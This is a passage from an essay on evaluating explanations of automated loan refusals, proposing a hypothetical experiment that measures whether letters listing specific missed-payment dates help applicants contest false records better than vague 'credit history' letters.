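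Cherry-picking is harder to detect because everything in the letter may be true and would then pass a faithfulness test. To find what the bank left out, an auditor has to try changes that the letter doesn't mention, such as resubmitting the woman's application with only the gender changed.

### Measuring whether people can contest a decision

Defenders of outcome measures can reply that they only need to test the right people on the right task. Contesting a decision is also a task, and experimenters can measure how well people do it.

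Suppose the bank recruits 100 people to play refused applicants and gives each of them a financial history. In 20 of the files, it adds a missed payment that never happened. Some participants receive a letter that blames their "credit history", while others receive one that lists the date of each missed payment. The results might be as follows for every 100 people who receive each letter:

| | Letter blaming credit history | Letter listing dates |
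|---|---|---|
| Files with a false record | 20 | 20 |
| False records that people challenge | 4 | 16 |
| Appeals by people whose files are correct | 30 | 8 |

The second letter is clearly better for applicants, and it saves the bank from handling 22 baseless appeals. A test on loan officers would have shown no difference, since they decide before anyone reads the letter. The experimenter could also measure how long applicants take to prepare an appeal and how satisfied they are with the letter, so the same three kinds of measure would apply.

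This answer deals with much of the objection about applicants, but it requires the experimenter to know what errors to include. Applicants can tell when a letter cites a missed payment that never happened, but they can't recognise discrimination from a letter that leaves it out. An experimenter who thought to test for discrimination could include some refusals based on gender and count how many people challenge them. If nobody did, that would show that the letters fail to expose it.

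The result also depends on how the bank handles appeals. If it rejects every appeal, even an excellent explanation will have a success rate of zero. An experiment on explanations should therefore have independent reviewers judge all the appeals by the same standard.

Some people can't win an appeal because the bank was right to refuse them, so true and false explanations would have the same success rate for them. But under the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, people who were correctly refused by an automated system have as much right as anyone else to know how the bank actually reached its decision.
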